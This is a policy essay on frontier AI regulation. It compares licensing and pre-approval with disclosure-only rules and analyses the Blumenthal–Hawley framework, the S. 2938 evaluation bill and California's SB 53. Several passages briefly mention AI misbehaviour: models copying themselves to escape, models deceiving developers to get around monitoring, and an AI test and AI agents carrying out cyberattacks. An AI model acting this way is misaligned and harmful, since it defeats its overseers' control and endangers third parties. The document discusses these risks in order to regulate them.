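# Licensing and pre-approval versus transparency-only rules for frontier AI

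## What licences, approvals and disclosure duties require

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some lawmakers have proposed requiring developers to get official permission before they train or release a model. Transparency-only rules require developers to publish or report information about their models and safety practices, but give no official the power to stop a release.

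In 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework with licences for advanced models, whereas California's SB 53, a 2025 law, relies on disclosure. Critics say licensing would shield existing companies from new competitors. Supporters answer that aircraft and medicines also need approval, and that a dangerous model may do harm before anyone can react to a published report.

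Most of these rules need to distinguish frontier developers from everyone else. Many lawmakers have done this by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second (roughly the speed of a high-end AI chip of 2023), would take just under four months at full speed to reach it.

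A developer can estimate training compute before there is a finished model to test, but compute is a rough measure of danger. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) point out in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* that a developer could build several models below the threshold and combine their outputs, and that a threshold based on size or compute misses small but powerful models.

### Seven instruments in order of strength

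Suppose a company called Alder has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and wants to release it on 1 March. The table shows what each of seven instruments would require of Alder, starting with the weakest. Real laws often combine several of them.

| Instrument | What Alder must do | Who decides, and when | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety practices and a report on the model | Nobody; Alder publishes by the release date | Release is lawful |
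| Registration | Enter the company or the model on an official list | An official may check that the entry is complete, usually before release | Release is lawful once Alder has filed |
| Outside audit | Open its records or its model to an independent assessor | The assessor reports, before or after release | Release is lawful |
| Government testing without a veto | Give government evaluators access to the model | The evaluators report, usually before release | Release is lawful |
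| Halt power | Obey any order to stop or restrict the model | An official who finds grounds for an order, before or after release | Release is lawful |
| Pre-approval | Apply for permission for this model and show that it is safe enough | An official, before training or before release | Release is unlawful |
| Developer licence | Qualify as a company, and go on qualifying | An official, before Alder builds or sells any frontier model | Release is unlawful |

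Under disclosure, Alder posts its documents and releases the model on 1 March. If the documents turn out to be false, the state may seek a penalty, but by then customers are using the model. Much therefore depends on whether anyone reads the documents and can act on them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics prepared for the state's governor, says transparency is most valuable when it is purposeful, actionable and focused on outcomes.

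To register, Alder tells the government that it and its model exist. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares this to ticking a box, but even registration takes staff and a willingness to enforce it. The paper cites the federal register of clinical trials, where almost 55% of a sample of trials broke the reporting rules despite possible fines of thousands of dollars a day, and officials avoided punishing anyone. Registration can also lead to stricter requirements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how companies might first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each run, and eventually need approval for some of them.

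An outside audit adds a second check on the developer. But as in accounting, Alder may choose and pay its own auditor, and Guha and colleagues warn that auditors hired this way may simply approve whatever their clients do. One remedy is for government to license the auditors. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta 2026) describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark under which licensed private regulators would compete to oversee AI developers, while government sets the outcomes and audits the regulators. Recent bills call similar bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. If a law forbids release without a clean audit, the auditor in effect holds a power of pre-approval.

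In government testing, public evaluators do the assessor's job. In the United States, these evaluators work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to a Hoover Institution paper, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators, and said that nothing in the order should be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. If the evaluators find that Alder's model helps with cyberattacks, they can tell Alder and ask it to wait. Alder has commercial and political reasons to agree, but the order does not require it to.

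With a halt power, an official can order a developer to stop, but must first notice the problem, gather evidence and be ready to defend the order in court. Timing matters because Alder can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but once it has published the model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model, other people will still have copies whatever the order says. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Without that ability, a halt order could be hard to carry out.

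Under pre-approval, Alder must justify its model to the regulator. It would typically submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear power plant does. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the Federal Aviation Administration as an example, which approves an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of duplicates. Software costs almost nothing to duplicate, so approval of the design would matter far more than approval of the copies. If the regulator has not answered by 1 March, Alder must wait, whether the official has a serious doubt or the office is short of staff.

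A developer licence applies to the company. Alder would need one before starting work on a frontier model, and could lose it later. Ranking it above pre-approval is a judgement call, because a licensed company may release new models without asking again, unless the law also requires approval for each one. But a company without a licence cannot work on frontier models at all. Licensing is therefore hardest on firms that do not yet have a licence, whereas pre-approval burdens established firms each time they release a new model.

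### What happens when the official does nothing

The most important division in the table is between halt power and pre-approval. In the rows above that line, Alder may release its model unless someone intervenes, while in the rows below it needs permission first. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, a study of permits in American administrative law, Biber and Ruhl (2016) call these defaults "permitted until prohibited" and "prohibited until permitted".

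An instrument's name does not reliably show its default. The federal Administrative Procedure Act counts a "registration" among its examples of a licence, and pesticide makers must "register" their products through a process in which an official weighs costs against benefits and then grants or refuses approval. A safer test is what a company may lawfully do if the agency has not replied by the deadline. Some systems are borderline, such as the notice-of-intent schemes Biber and Ruhl describe, in which a company announces its plan and may go ahead unless the agency moves to stop it. A pre-approval law that treated silence after, say, 60 days as consent would work in much the same way.

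American chemicals law offers an unusually clear comparison, because Congress changed what happens when the regulator doesn't act and left much of the surrounding procedure in place. Under the old Toxic Substances Control Act (U.S. Code, 2011), a manufacturer had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days' notice before making a new chemical. If EPA found no issue and took no action in that time, it dropped the case and the company could start production, according to Bloomberg Environment's *New Chemicals Under New TSCA*. In June 2016 a new law required EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before it could reach the market. If EPA misses its deadline, it refunds the fee but must still make a decision, according to its *Day 90 Report* (2016), so the manufacturer has to keep waiting.

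The switch improved safety. Under the old law, EPA would have dropped a chemical from review if the only problem was that the agency knew too little about it. Now EPA can issue an order restricting the chemical for that reason alone. Supporters of pre-approval want the same approach for AI models whose abilities nobody fully understands.

It also brought delay. EPA had 334 notices under review on the day the law took effect. About three months later it had closed 43 of them. Only 22 had received a favourable finding, while companies had withdrawn eight and EPA had rejected 13 as incomplete or invalid. Some of the backlog was older than the law, since EPA had already stopped the clock on 199 of the 334 at the companies' request. But delays continued for years. According to *New Chemicals Program* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, EPA typically met the initial 90-day deadline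 less than 10% of the time in reviews completed from 2017 to 2022. Of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 reported delays and six said the process gave existing chemicals a competitive advantage over new ones. The interviews do not represent the whole industry and GAO did not check every statement, so the figure on deadlines is firmer evidence. A rival may overtake a frontier model within months, so a similar delay could use up much of the model's commercial life.

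### Two meanings of "barrier to entry"

The complaint about existing chemicals concerns a barrier to entry, a cost or obstacle that makes it harder for a new firm to compete with established ones. Biber and Ruhl regard permits in general as such barriers. Paperwork and legal advice cost a small firm about as much as a large one, and a firm that has been through the process once finds renewal easier. Economists disagree about what counts as a barrier, and two definitions dominate the legal debate.

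Joe Bain defined a barrier to entry as anything that lets established firms keep prices above the lowest achievable cost over the long run without attracting entrants. George Stigler defined it as a cost that an entrant must bear but firms already in the industry do not. *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) uses a small model to show how much these definitions can differ, and the model is easy to adapt to a licence.

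Suppose buyers want Q = 1 − P units of a product at price P, and production costs nothing once a firm has paid for its licence. The licence costs 0.12, which a firm can't recover by leaving the market. One established firm has already paid. If it is alone in the market, it earns the most, 0.25, by selling 1/2 at a price of 1/2. If a second firm, Alder, enters and each firm chooses its output given the other's, the price falls to 1/3 and each firm takes in 1/9, or about 0.11. This is less than the 0.12 Alder would pay for the licence, so Alder doesn't enter and the price remains 1/2.

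Bain would find a barrier here, because customers keep paying the monopoly price and no firm enters to undercut it. Stigler would find none, because the established firm paid the same 0.12. If the law had exempted the established firm and charged only Alder, both would find a barrier. The FTC (2005), one of the two federal competition agencies, notes that American courts have generally used definitions closer to Bain's. Schmalensee thinks this is right for competition law, where the aim is to learn whether new firms could undo a price rise, and in his model only the entrant's cost affects that. Stigler's definition is still useful for judging an AI law because it identifies rules that treat newcomers worse than incumbents, though it misses rules that treat both alike and still leave the market with a single seller.

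### Stigler's theory of regulation

Stigler also made the best-known argument for suspecting that industries want such rules. The problem is usually called regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) does not use the phrase, but its central thesis is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry may want four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complements, and help fixing prices.

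A subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it, whereas a limit on entry keeps the gains with the existing firms. Stigler therefore hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a single new trunk airline in the 33 years since its creation. He also cited road haulage, where the number of federally licensed carriers fell from 20,788 in 1945 to 15,923 in 1959 even as the freight they carried grew greatly.

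A rule that costs each consumer a little and earns a few firms a lot will attract organised support and hardly any organised opposition, because consumers each lose too little to make it worth learning about the rule. The industry can also offer political parties the votes and money they need.

Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his thesis. He tested whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws earlier, across 11 occupations from barbers to veterinarians. All nine statistically significant results pointed the way he expected, but more than half of the results were not significant, and he called them "not robust". He also accepted that some regulation burdens the industry it covers, and that politics tends to favour small firms more than the market would. When the government handed out oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners received 11.4% of their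 daily needs and the largest 3.8%. Later scholars remain divided. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) includes a sceptical note by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and an essay by Richard Epstein arguing that industry often comes second to other interest groups.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that established developers would rather have a licence that limits the number of competitors than a disclosure duty that anyone can meet. Stigler also expected licensing to be rarer where the customers are businesses, which can organise against it, and his comparison of licensed and unlicensed professions fitted that expectation. Frontier developers might therefore not get the licensing they prefer, because they sell a large part of their output to other companies, which would have to pay any price increase that limited competition allowed.

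## The Blumenthal–Hawley proposals of 2023 and 2025

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should consider licensing the most powerful AI models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri led the Republican side. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

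### The hearing of May 2023

Altman gave the fullest version of the plan when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what they would do as king or queen for a day. According to the rush transcript in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to take the licence away from companies that broke the rules. The plan also included pre-approval. Each model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and outside experts would audit the results. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that the agency might be American or global.

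Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to set the threshold for requiring a licence. Altman thought training compute would be the easiest measure, though the threshold would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred one based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for much more capable future systems, not the models of 2023. Taken literally, his answer means that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, might not have needed a licence.

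Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded two AI companies and often criticised the industry, wanted a review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new medicines. A developer would have to make a safety case, and qualified outsiders would judge whether the benefits outweighed the harms. A second body would monitor products after release and could recall them. Marcus tied the review to the number of users, because he worried about releases to a hundred million people but was more relaxed about one million or ten million. Such a rule would let a new company start selling before paying for a review, but it would do little about a model that is dangerous in the hands of a few people.

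Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with both. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can simply build a nuclear power plant, and asked whether AI needed an agency too. "I don't think so," Montgomery answered, though she conceded that some AI tools might need a licence. When Senator Cory Booker questioned her later, she agreed that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

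The witnesses themselves warned that an agency could harm competition. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong, Altman described a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus cited regulatory capture and described an agency that would only "keep out the little players". Altman also told Booker that few companies could train frontier models in any case, because of the resources required. He saw this as a danger but also a benefit, since the government would have fewer companies to watch. Critics have since treated the whole proposal as an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors.

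Hawley and Blumenthal, who would soon propose a licensing body, both had doubts about agencies. Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the developers. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, said that Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

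### *Frontier AI Regulation*

Less than two months after the hearing, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), then the main scholarly case for licensing. The group included academics, policy researchers, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety.

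They gave three reasons why ordinary product regulation might fail. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers do not know how to reliably stop a released model from causing harm, because users find ways around the safeguards. And models spread quickly, through theft, imitation or open publication.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks. First, experts from government, industry and elsewhere would develop safety standards covering risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny, release decisions based on the assessed risk, and monitoring afterwards. Second, developers would register and report to regulators so that officials could anticipate developments. Third, government would make companies comply, either by giving a supervisor power to punish violations or by requiring a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps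 to train one. They saw the advantage of a licence as being that it applies before a violation occurs, whereas a penalty comes only afterwards.

They did not recommend licensing every large model immediately, because they thought the burden might be out of proportion to the risk from 2023 systems. The case for a licence also depended on the earlier steps, since an official with no standard to apply can only approve everyone or decide by discretion. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework reversed this order by proposing a licence first and leaving the standards for later. Their 2025 bill started with testing and deferred the licence.

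### The one-page framework of September 2023

In September 2023 Senator Blumenthal's office published the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It fits on one page, and licensing is the first of its five headings. The others cover legal liability, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children.

Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The second category extends well beyond frontier developers. A small firm that sells face-matching software to police departments would have to register even if it had trained its model on a handful of chips.

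A licence would depend on four programmes that the developer must maintain:

- Risk management, meaning a process for finding possible harms and reducing them.
- Pre-deployment testing, to look for problems before customers use the model.
- Data governance, meaning control over what data the developer collects and how it uses them.
- Adverse incident reporting, so that the oversight body learns when something has gone wrong.

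Under the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework, an oversight body could audit companies that apply for licences, and state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers. The body would also run a public database of AI models and incidents. People harmed by AI would gain a right to sue, an idea Hawley had raised at a Senate hearing.

The framework also partly addresses Hawley's complaint about capture. It would subject the body's staff to strong conflict-of-interest rules, to limit capture and the "revolving door" between the regulator and the companies it regulates. Such rules could stop an official from approving a model while holding shares in its developer or negotiating for a job there, but companies could still lobby for standards that suit them. The rules might also make it harder to hire the scientific experts Blumenthal wanted, because many of them work for those companies.

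Much of what would decide how the licence worked in practice is missing.

| Open question | What the framework provides | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which general-purpose models are covered? | One example, GPT-4 | Whether a start-up with a smaller model needs a licence |
| What is the pass mark? | The developer must maintain four programmes | Whether a well-run company could still release a dangerous model |
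| How soon must the body decide? | No deadline | How long an applicant with no other product goes without income |
| Can a rejected applicant appeal? | No procedure | Whether a newcomer can challenge a refusal quickly and cheaply |
| What about open-weight models? | No specific rule, but limits on transfers of advanced models to China, Russia and other countries | Whether developers may publish weights that anyone abroad can download |
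| Are registration and licensing the same? | Both words, with no definition of either | Whether a company may go ahead if the body never replies |

The framework doesn't make clear how much discretion officials would have to refuse a licence. Companies must "register", but the heading refers to a "licensing regime", and audits apply to companies "seeking licenses". This could mean that a company registers, shows that it has the four programmes and receives a licence more or less automatically, or that officials judge the quality of each programme and may refuse. The framework also doesn't specify whether the licence belongs to the company or to each model. The conditions concern the company, which suggests a developer licence, but *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted strict regulation, describes licences for models.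 The framework doesn't mention revoking licences, a power that both Graham and Altman had thought essential.

Supporters saw these gaps too. The Center for AI Policy wanted the eventual law to define which systems needed a licence, with thresholds that would change as algorithms became more efficient. It also wanted a fast track for models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those for forecasting demand or detecting fraud. Under its proposal, officials would examine each model's safeguards and dangerous abilities, as well as the developer's security against theft, so they would be judging the model rather than checking the company's programmes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that government must define safety, responsibility and harm before it can sensibly license anyone.

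Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called the framework "a strong and positive step", according to the Center for AI Policy. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer, so his endorsement supports the theory that established firms welcome licensing, but only weakly, because the one-page framework did not yet specify what a licence would cost or whom it would exclude.

### What the 2025 bill would require

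CSET noted news reports that the framework would become the basis of a bill. On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which is much narrower than the framework. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and report to Congress, but it would not create a licence or an independent oversight body.

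The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This gives new companies with smaller models some protection against officials who might want to extend the rules to them. The drawback, which Altman had described in 2023, is that if developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute, those models fall outside the programme until Congress acts.

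A company can also be covered without having trained a large model itself, because the definition of a developer includes anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use. For example, a start-up that substantially modifies another company's open-weight model for use in hospitals would have the same duties as the original developer if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill doesn't define "substantially" and has no exemption for small companies, so the compute threshold would offer little protection to those that adapt large models.

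Every covered developer would have to participate in the programme and hand over whatever materials the department needs to run it. These may include the system's code, training data and weights, and details of its architecture and training. The duty applies once a company takes steps to begin a training run. Developers would disclose much more than they would in a published safety report, but only to the government. The weights are often a developer's most valuable asset, and each additional copy gives thieves another target. The bill has no rules of its own on how the department must store the weights or when it must delete them.

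Nobody may "deploy" an advanced system for commercial use without complying with those two duties. Deploying means releasing, selling or giving access to the system outside the developer's custody, and it expressly includes an open-source release. A developer may therefore publish its weights only if it has met the same conditions as a company selling access.

Violating either the duties or the ban would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, with no upper limit. A company that refused to hand over its weights would owe the fine even if it had released nothing. Because the minimum is the same for every company, it would ruin a start-up with $50 million in the bank within two months, while a large developer might treat it as a business expense for some time.

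The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its testers would try to break through a system's safeguards at least as skilfully as real attackers might, and outside assessors would take part where feasible. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks found in its system. The testers would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include use as a weapon by foreign enemies, threats to critical infrastructure, deception of a system's operators, loss of control and a significant erosion of "economic competition". The programme could itself affect competition, because it would add to the cost of entering the market.

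Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan recommending a permanent system of federal oversight, and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements" based on the test results, and outline how government could monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. The programme itself would develop options, possibly including nationalisation, for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines partly by an ability to match or exceed people at most tasks. None of these measures would take effect without another law.

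The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill has no separate end date for the ban on deployment, but there would be little left to enforce without a programme to participate in.

### Whether the bill requires government approval

The bill sets no safety criteria that a model must meet and does not provide for any clearance, but some early press coverage described it as requiring pre-approval. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that the bill would prohibit a model's deployment until it met "required safety criteria", and that developers would pay $1 million for each day a tool operated without "government clearance". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* was more accurate, reporting that developers would have to submit their models for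 testing before release.

Even that goes slightly beyond the bill's wording, which requires developers to provide materials "on request" but does not separately require them to notify the department before a release. The announcement from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), likewise described developers submitting product information before deployment. The department could probably arrange for earlier submission by making regular requests or treating advance notice as part of participation, but the bill leaves that to the officials who run the programme.

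Permission to release a model would depend on whether the developer has cooperated, not on the test results. Suppose a company called Alder plans to release its model on 1 March. If Alder has joined the programme and answered every request, it may release the model on that date, even if the department has not begun its tests. If the tests are complete and show that the model gives useful help with biological weapons, Alder receives a report describing the risk but may still release the model. If the department has asked for the weights and Alder has refused, the release is unlawful however safe the model is.

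The bill requires developers to "participate in the program" but doesn't define participation. If it means enrolling and cooperating, Alder can release while the tests continue. If it means completing the tests, Alder must wait for the department, which has no deadline and could take months. The first reading fits the text better, because the programme is to "offer" testing and its stated purpose is to gather data for Congress. But a cautious company might wait anyway to avoid the risk of a fine of $1 million a day.

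Officials could also exert pressure by requesting more data or documents, since Alder must supply them before it can be sure a release is lawful. Alder could object that the material isn't necessary for the programme, but it would have to argue this in court while its rivals went on selling. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog on chemical-industry security rules, concluded in its *Review* (2025) that the bill gives the department no direct power to regulate developers, yet still amounts to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one. The description of the bill is right. The prediction is plausible but less certain, since an active scheme would need a further law and the programme has an end date.

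In the order of instruments set out earlier, S. 2938 belongs with government testing without a veto, but it makes testing compulsory and bans releases by companies that refuse to take part. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie gave the supporters' case, emphasising test data that could guide later rules. Compulsory testing improves on voluntary testing because a company with something to hide could no longer decline. It is not enough, however, for anyone who believes that a single release could cause a catastrophe, because the department could know exactly what was wrong with a model and still have no power under the bill to stop its release.

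The lack of a pass mark also avoids a problem that the bill's definitions would create. The bill defines loss of control to include any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which all current models occasionally do, so a rule against such behaviour would require officials to refuse every one of them. If officials could make exceptions, decisions would depend heavily on their discretion, and established companies, with more lawyers and experience, would be better placed to argue their case. A workable pass mark would need measurable limits on particular dangers, which the testing programme is supposed to help Congress write.

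The 2025 bill would be less of an obstacle to a new developer than the 2023 framework might have become. Nobody would decide whether the developer was fit to enter the market, and the bill would not cap the number of competitors. The costs would come from preparing materials, securing the transfer of weights and answering requests. Established developers would face the same duties, so these costs would not be a barrier to entry under Stigler's definition, although they could still deter a small firm.

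### What the senators have proposed since

Hawley and Blumenthal have also worked together on AI bills that do not deal with permission to build frontier models. In July 2025, two months before S. 2938, they introduced one on the personal data that companies use to train models. They have proposed another, the GUARD Act, which Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) describes as an attempt to shield children from chatbots.

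S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. In March 2026 it gained a cosponsor there, Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, who had also taken part in the 2023 hearing. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), the bill might now get a committee hearing because Blackburn chaired a subcommittee, though industry opposition could still stop it. A copy of LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, saved in June 2026, listed no action after the referral.

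The senators gained a new argument in July 2026, when an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the incident and called the conduct "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In September both senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. In a letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), they cited AI agents that had hacked into public websites and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

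The bill's ban on deployment would not by itself have prevented the July attack. A developer running its own test has not deployed the system in the bill's sense, because it has not given anyone outside the company access. The department could have asked for the model earlier and might have warned OpenAI about what it could do, but only a rule covering training or internal use could have required the company to stop.

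Hawley has meanwhile returned to the idea he raised in 2023. On 30 September 2026 he held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents, where he called for new regulation. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Edward Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Liability needs no licensing agency and leaves any company free to enter the market, but it works mainly through the threat of punishment after harm occurs. Some bills from late 2026 would instead require companies to get permission.

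S. 2938 was still waiting for a vote in mid-September 2026. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action on AI before the House recess, which would last until after the November elections. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the senators will have to introduce it again.

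## California's SB 53 and the state disclosure laws

On 29 September 2025, the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, California enacted its own law for frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It took effect at the start of 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. According to Lawfare, that bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice, and SB 53 follows the approach of their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

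The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Legislators had narrowed the bill further during 2025 to address opponents' objections. They dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

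### Two tiers of developer

SB 53 covers "frontier developers," meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large frontier developer" is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of any company that controls it or that it controls.

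| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | No | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
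| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Pay up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A smaller developer that ignores its reporting duties faces no fine under the act, because the penalty section applies only to large developers. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue the company.

A company that had $40 million in revenue last year and has just trained its first frontier model can release the model with a short report and no safety framework. Unless a much larger company controls it, the heavier duties would begin only in the January after its annual revenue passes $500 million. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sold very little would also be in the lower tier, even if its model were as dangerous as any on the market. The legislature accepted this gap, but it wrote in the act's findings that smaller companies'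 models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be needed.

Companies that adapt other developers' models also seem less likely to be covered by SB 53 than they would be by S. 2938. SB 53's compute count includes later fine-tuning, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. On the most natural reading, the act does not cover a start-up that uses a little compute to adapt a large open-weight model for hospitals.

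Only the legislature can change these thresholds. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027. The department will have to account for the possibility that developers can now build leading models with less compute.

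One measure in the act could also make it easier to enter the market. A consortium would plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power, but this measure takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### What developers must publish and report

A large developer's framework must explain the company's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model could be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year.

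These duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Fraud that costs a million people $100 each would fall outside the definition because the losses would total only $100 million.

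Alder must publish a transparency report by 1 March, the day it releases its model. There is no waiting period. As a smaller developer, Alder would list its website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A reader could not judge from these items whether the model is dangerous. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

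Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency. The summaries are normally due every three months and remain confidential. This requirement covers models before release, unlike the ban in S. 2938.

Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

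- Theft, alteration or unauthorised use of a model's weights that leads to death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

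The act's whistleblower protections cover employees who assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. They may report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Legislators removed contractors from these protections, and an engineer with no safety duties must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

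Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Some redaction is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helps with weapons could be dangerous. But readers cannot check whether a company removed information because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

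### How a company's own promises bind it

No official approves a framework, and the act sets no level of safety that a framework must reach. Suppose Alder is now a large developer, and its framework allows the release of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, as long as a vice-president signs the decision. If the framework covers all ten topics, the attorney general would struggle to show that it breaks the act. The state could not order Alder to adopt a stricter policy or to delay the release while officials studied the model.

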